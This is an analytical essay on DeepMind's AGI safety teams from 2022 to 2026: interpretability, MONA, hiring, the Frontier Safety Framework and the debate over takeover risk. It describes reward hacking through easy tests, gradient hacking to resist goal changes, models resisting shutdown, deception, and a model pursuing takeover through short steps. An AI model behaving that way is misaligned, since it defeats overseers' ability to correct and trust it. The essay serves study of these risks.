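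A related project tried to find out what a model believes. Some researchers hoped that a model would contain only a few patterns that behave like truth, and that checking each one would reveal the model's own beliefs. According to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, the team found many prominent patterns with some of the right properties, and these caused errors in several of the proposed methods. The result was discouraging for anyone hoping to establish whether a model *knowingly* does something wrong, though the team had wanted a more decisive demonstration.

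The team then turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognise. The team designed two improved types and released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

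Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which add up a model's internal signals using weights learned from labelled examples. Because of this and parallel work, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

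*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks, including finding poor-quality data. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible explanation. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The team had judged its improved designs partly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, but in this test reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to whether a design had found the real features.

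Shah and Farquhar call the team's later approach pragmatic. Researchers now start from a safety problem and measure whether looking inside the model helps to solve it. Google DeepMind advertised jobs in a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, which would use such methods to make the company's products safer. Shah aimed to have methods ready in 2025 that beat those based on a model's behaviour, even if they were only faster or cheaper. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a separate group at Google with adding probes, in collaboration with the team, to the versions of Gemini in public use.

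The probes that help stop people from misusing Gemini are the clearest practical result of the interpretability work, but they serve a narrower purpose than the team had in 2022. They do not show whether Gemini is deceiving anyone. A probe that reliably detected deception would be much harder to train and test, because researchers would need examples in which they already knew the model was being deceptive.

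### Process-based feedback and MONA

The process-based feedback project addressed the concern behind one of the conceptual projects, that people might come to judge AI systems only by results. A system rewarded only for results may reach them by methods nobody would approve of. If people judge each step instead, they can reject a bad method before it succeeds.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone, using school mathematics problems. Both methods gave about as many correct answers, and judging only the final answer required less work from people. But getting correct reasoning required either feedback on the steps or a second model whose scores resembled such feedback. Their best results reduced the share of wrong final answers from the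 previous best of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent, and the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, among those with the right answer, from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

The second improvement matters more for safety, because an overseer who looked only at final answers would have missed those errors. But school mathematics is an easy case, since people can tell whether each step is correct. A more capable system could take a step that looked sensible but prepared for something the overseer would reject.

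The team's later method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), addresses this possibility. Suppose an AI system writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. Ordinary training gives the first step credit for the later reward, so the system can learn to write tests that are too easy. MONA gives the first step no credit for what happens later and instead rewards it according to how useful the overseer expects the tests to be. The system then benefits from making the tests easy only if the overseer prefers easy tests.

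Shah and Farquhar see the main benefit of MONA as removing the incentive to cheat over several steps, even when the overseer could not detect the cheating. Step-by-step feedback alone does not guarantee this, because a system can still learn to prepare for later rewards if its training gives earlier steps credit for them. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead, so the system can still learn long plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee. However, it cannot learn a brilliant plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, so the overseer must still be able to judge each step well.

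### Choosing projects by argument

The case for the portfolio is that nobody knew in 2022 which approaches would work, and a small team could try several and drop the failures. The team did so when it moved on from grokking and, after disappointing tests, put much less effort into sparse autoencoders. The work on probes also shows the value of trying things, because the simple method used for comparison turned out to be more useful than the ambitious one the researchers were testing.

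The arguments for the projects were a better guide to which problems were important than to whether a piece of research would help solve them. Predicting sudden new abilities would be useful, but a good theory of grokking in small networks did not make it possible. The same was true of finding meaningful features inside models. In both cases the weak point was the step from scientific understanding to practical use. A theory of change has to include that step, but it is hard to check by argument. The team could have discovered the problem with sparse autoencoders sooner by comparing them with probes at the start.

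MONA is a better example of the value of conceptual reasoning. One can work out from the training rule alone that MONA gives no reward for setting up a later trick, but only experiments can show how much it reduces performance.

A harder objection is that individually sensible projects can together leave important work undone. None of the seven projects in 2022 was about monitoring AI systems in use, which became a priority for experiments only around 2024. In October 2024 Shah, Farquhar and Dragan acknowledged that the team's main bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". They pointed out that even perfect oversight in training might not stop a system from misbehaving in new situations. They were already preparing the more systematic plan that the team published in 2025.

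In February 2025 members still mostly chose their own projects, provided they could convince Shah of the theory of change and find collaborators, though the subteam dealing with severe risks from new models assigned more of its tasks. Shah had thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but he now preferred work that Google would eventually use or that was hard to do outside a leading AI company. He encouraged members to pursue other ideas with outside researchers. He also favoured "roofshots", fairly obvious jobs that needed doing well, over attempts at a breakthrough. He guessed that his opinions determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called that figure completely made up.

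Adding safety features to Gemini is slow. Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that it involves hundreds of interacting constraints, and that one change can have unpredictable effects on the rest. The team had long avoided such work because it took a lot of effort and the models of the time seemed poor guides to future risks. By July 2026 it had changed its mind, partly because it thought current models were probably similar to those that would soon speed up AI research. That is a good reason to work on Gemini now, but it doesn't show that the team was wrong in 2022, when the available models were much less like the systems it was worried about.

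## Whom the teams wanted to hire, and what the post shows about DeepMind's strategy

In 2022 Shah and Irving wanted to hire research scientists and research engineers for both teams, and software engineers for the Scalable Alignment Team. The jobs overlapped, and a research engineer could propose and lead a project, but scientists needed a stronger publication record and software engineers needed more skill with large shared codebases. The Scalable Alignment Team would also hire cognitive scientists with no machine learning experience. Debate only works if people judge arguments well, so the team needed staff who could run experiments on human judges.

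Shah and Irving tried not to discourage good applicants. Engineers did not need a doctorate, and scientists could do without one if they showed comparable research skill, though Shah and Irving did not expect to see such candidates. As a rough test for research engineers, they said they would probably want to interview anyone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

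Applicants did not have to know the alignment literature well, but they did have to reason about AI systems that nobody had built yet. For example, an interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant would attempt gradient hacking if it learned how its training worked. In gradient hacking, an AI system deliberately influences its own training, for instance to stop developers from changing its goals. Candidates were free to ask what the term meant, and the question is too vague to have a right answer. Interviewers wanted to see how candidates approached a confusing question, because alignment researchers face such questions all the time.

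Shah wrote in the comments that applicants for scientist roles would have a coding interview, but he set no fixed pass mark. He could imagine hiring someone who did only fairly well on machine learning and rather badly on coding if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. He also asked applicants to explain separately why alignment interested them, because he often could not tell from a cover letter whether someone lacked interest or just hadn't mentioned it.

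The February 2025 advert repeated the advice about doctorates and gradient hacking, but the team planned to favour engineers in the first round of hiring. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who would get an obvious improvement working rather than look for the ideal method and write a paper about it. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) asked researchers to be fairly skilled engineers too. They let candidates use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, in every engineering interview, and expected most of those who chose not to to fail. The interviews therefore test how much a candidate can get done with AI help, which was hardly a consideration in 2022.

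Farquhar and Shah also wanted people who believed that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. In 2022, the Scalable Alignment Team had been willing to hire people who cared mainly about other harms from language models, as long as they wanted to remove harms that are hard for humans to detect.

### A description, a plan and a policy

In most of the 2022 post, team leaders Shah and Irving describe what their colleagues were doing and why. The part about AI systems criticising themselves is also a plan, but only one team's. Shah and Irving did not commit DeepMind to anything, so none of the post is company policy, though it is easy to read it as DeepMind's strategy for making AGI safe.

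The Alignment Team did not have one shared plan at that point. In a comment later in 2022, Shah wrote that one could discuss the agendas of particular people on the safety teams, but there was no single "unified agenda". He warned that the projects he listed might not represent the views of DeepMind, or even of its safety researchers as a group.

By March 2023 the team had an overall plan, which Krakovna and Shah set out in their slides. They pictured training as a path through a space of possible models, which by default ends among highly capable models that cause catastrophic harm. The team hoped to find a critical point on the path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and intervene there so that training led to an aligned model instead. It would use debate and red teaming to help build that model, and interpretability and tests of a model's capabilities to detect a dangerous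 one. Krakovna and Shah thought OpenAI had a similar plan for building aligned models, but they were less confident than OpenAI that such a plan would work by default, so they relied more on detecting danger.

The plan assumed that researchers could intervene early enough to make a difference before training produced a misaligned superintelligence, so their methods did not need to withstand one. Researchers would also have some advantages over the model, since they could restart training and choose exactly what data it saw.

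DeepMind had not endorsed the slides, and the team dropped the original title, "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", because some readers had assumed that the slides contained everything the team had thought about. Since a talk devoted to the team's plan did not represent the company's position, a job advert from the year before is very unlikely to.

In the December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Shah whether the AGI Safety and Alignment Team could veto the training or release of a model. Shah said its role was advisory. If he thought something was wrong, he would tell his manager, Anca Dragan, who helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agreed, she would recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule them both. Shah disliked the question because it implied that the team and the company were adversaries, whereas he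 sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. This arrangement may be a healthy way to run a company, but because the team can be overruled, outsiders can't treat its plans as promises.

### Existential risk and the largest models

The post is better evidence on two narrower points. First, it shows that DeepMind allowed its staff to say openly, while recruiting, that they were trying to reduce existential risk. They also discussed it inside the company, where a two-hour workshop on alignment had drawn more than 100 people. In the February 2025 advert, Shah rejected the idea that AI companies fund such work to improve their image. He argued that DeepMind's founders had taken an interest in AGI safety in 2010, when it could only harm their prospects. This is a reasonable argument that the concern was sincere, but it does not show how much the concern influences decisions. Shah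 acknowledged that some people with a say at Google do not take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent business can take priority over it.

The post also shows that DeepMind closely tied some of its safety work to its largest models. The Scalable Alignment Team worked with the people who pretrained those models. Its examples of work it had done with other teams included the papers that introduced Gopher and RETRO, a language model that looks up relevant passages in an enormous collection of text.

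An obvious objection to these two papers is that a safety team may bring dangerous AI closer by helping to make language models more capable. Other safety researchers have warned in general terms that attempts to make AI safer can backfire this way.

Irving gave Filan two reasons for working on language models. The first was that people explain what they want in words, so a system meant to do what they want must be able to discuss it with them, whatever its job. Researchers who studied alignment in robots would have to work on language as well, so using language models saves them the work on robots. The second reason was that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had started with thought experiments and simple mathematical models, and had reached a point where only real conversations could resolve many of the remaining uncertainties.

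Irving knew that this work might speed up AGI, and he said that any case for it had to rest on differential progress, meaning that people's understanding of AI systems keeps pace with what the systems can do. This is a better defence of GopherCite and debate than of Gopher and RETRO. Safety researchers needed a large language model for their experiments, but they didn't necessarily have to help build one. They could plausibly reply that DeepMind would have built the models anyway and that taking part gave them access and influence, but an outsider would find this hard to check.

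### Evaluations, thresholds and commitments

Shah and Irving did not mention dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model is capable of severe harm, regardless of how it tends to behave. They also did not name any threshold at which DeepMind would change its plans, or any commitment by the company. A job advert would naturally leave these out, but they make up much of what AI companies now publish as safety policy.

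The evaluations came first. The March 2023 slides listed evaluations, scalable oversight and interpretability as DeepMind's three especially big bets. By 2024 the team had published a broad set of evaluations and run them on several of Google's models.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework set seven thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the first autonomy level, for example, if it could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented computers. The company aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and after every three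 months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give warning well before a model reached a critical level, so that it would not get there unnoticed between rounds.

Google DeepMind has since revised the framework three times.

| Version | Date | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical capability levels |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Clearer safeguards for each level, and a section on misalignment |
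| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels, for less severe risks |

Shah and Farquhar say that version 2.0 made Google the first company to cover misalignment in such a framework. Version 3.0 added manipulation, which means misusing a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind told Axios that its tests for manipulation include studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

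Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies on their safety practices, soon criticized the first version in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024). He thought the planned tests seemed reasonable but pointed out that the framework often used the word "aim" and never used "commit". DeepMind had described several levels of safeguards without saying which test results would trigger them. Stein-Perlman had heard that the safety team had better and more detailed plans, and he hoped DeepMind would publish them in its own name. He suspected that the company had rushed to publish the framework before an international summit in Seoul the following week. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

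Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses part of this criticism. A worrying test result leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, and the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same requirement applies to high-risk uses inside the company. The first version covered only external releases.

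Google DeepMind still decides what counts as acceptable, and it may choose the specific safeguards only once a model has reached the level. It can also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if a rival has already released a similarly capable one with few safeguards. This is logical for each release on its own, but it lets one careless company lower the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind also reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more.

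In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah defended the absence of commitments. He argued first that research can overturn what once looked like good practice. A few years earlier, many people had wanted to include more alignment research in pretraining data so that models could help with it. Many now want to remove that research, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how researchers plan to catch such models. He also argued that companies can abandon commitments anyway. Anthropic had used strong language in the first version of its policy and later removed some of it. Shah thought Google's more cautious wording gave the public a better idea of what Google would do.

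Shah would rather have outside experts inspect what companies actually do, or grade them on it. His favourite example was AI Lab Watch, the scorecard Stein-Perlman runs, so the two agree that outside scrutiny is valuable. Shah is right that a published promise does not bind a company, but one makes it easier to notice when the company changes its mind, as his own example of Anthropic shows. Stein-Perlman had also asked companies to publish their plans alongside firm commitments and to say clearly which are which, which would leave room for the flexibility Shah wants.

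Shah is also less keen than many safety researchers on testing for dangerous capabilities just before each release. A launch date pressures staff to test quickly, and he thinks capabilities grow smoothly enough that recent tests with a good safety margin are usually enough. He makes an exception for a model's propensity to behave badly, which can change a lot between versions.

Google's conduct in 2026 is better evidence of its policy than the 2022 post, because the company acted in its own name and gave up an immediate public launch. On 30 September it said that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which followed in October, covers assessments against the framework's capability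 levels and independent testing. The framework's wording does not guarantee that Google would do the same under stronger commercial pressure.

### One team and one roadmap

By 2024 the Alignment Team and the Scalable Alignment Team had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. One part worked on alignment, including debate and interpretability, and another, called Frontier Safety, worked on the framework and its evaluations. Shah said that year that the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on whom one counted.

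In February 2025 Shah listed a public roadmap for AGI safety among the team's goals for the year. The resulting plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah and colleagues, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The plan for misuse is to identify dangerous capabilities and keep them from people who would abuse them. To address misalignment, developers first try to train an aligned model, using methods such as debate. They then restrict and monitor what the model does, so that it can do only limited harm if the training has failed.

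The second line of defence is the biggest difference from the 2022 post, in which Shah and Irving wrote almost entirely about making models trustworthy and understanding them. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that the team's approach had hardly changed in outline since the roadmap. They also listed a "coherent overall approach" among the things that distinguish the team from safety teams at other companies, a claim Shah could not have made in 2022.

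The team's attitude to current models has changed more. It long avoided work on aligning Gemini, but now has a group that studies how the later stages of training affect Gemini's behaviour and tests changes in the real product. Shah and Farquhar think choices made now may shape later models, and they want to be ready in case near-future versions of Gemini drive AI research. They concede that the team's focus on future systems probably delayed its useful work on current ones. The team also expects that monitoring AI systems in use will soon become essential to safety.

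### Shah and Irving in 2026

Irving left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and became its chief scientist. He told Reed that he had joined mainly to influence policy. He later left for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, originally called Sequent. Resolution pursues several approaches to alignment at once and does much more mathematical theory than the AI companies do.

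He now thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, where one more person would make a bigger difference. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams probably do more than anyone else to make AI systems safe at a technical level. Both views can be right, since company teams could matter a great deal and still need another recruit less than governments or nonprofits do.

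They disagree more directly about the danger. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He accepts that developers could easily and accidentally train a model to deceive people. But developers train models on tasks that last a week, or perhaps a month at most, so he expects such a model to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. It would have reason to take over the world only if it had a much longer-term and more ambitious goal. Shah thinks training on short tasks could produce such a goal, but he knows of no argument that it would do so by default. He also expects researchers to see many of the underlying problems in advance and make progress on them.

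Irving called this argument "completely wrong" when Reed described it to him. He thought it confused the length of a plan with the length of the tasks within it. A model could spend a week writing a plan that would take several years, then carry it out in steps of less than a week each, correcting its mistakes as it went.

This is a strong reply to Reed's version of the argument, that models would not learn to take over the world because their training tasks are too short for that strategy to work. It is weaker against Shah's version, which was mainly about what a model would want. Irving's example shows that a model trained on short tasks might be *able* to carry out a long plan, but it assumes that the model already has a long-term goal. On that point, he argues separately that if a model already cheats in small ways, there is no reason to expect it to become good once it realises that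 it could get away with something much bigger.

Irving sees no strong argument that the companies' mixture of methods will be enough for superintelligence. Shah does not claim that current models' good behaviour settles the question, and told 80,000 Hours that they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him, such as reasoning that people cannot follow. Irving would slow AI development now. Shah thinks the main obstacle to a worldwide pause is disagreement over whether AI would take over, and that good scientific evidence either way would do the most to resolve it.
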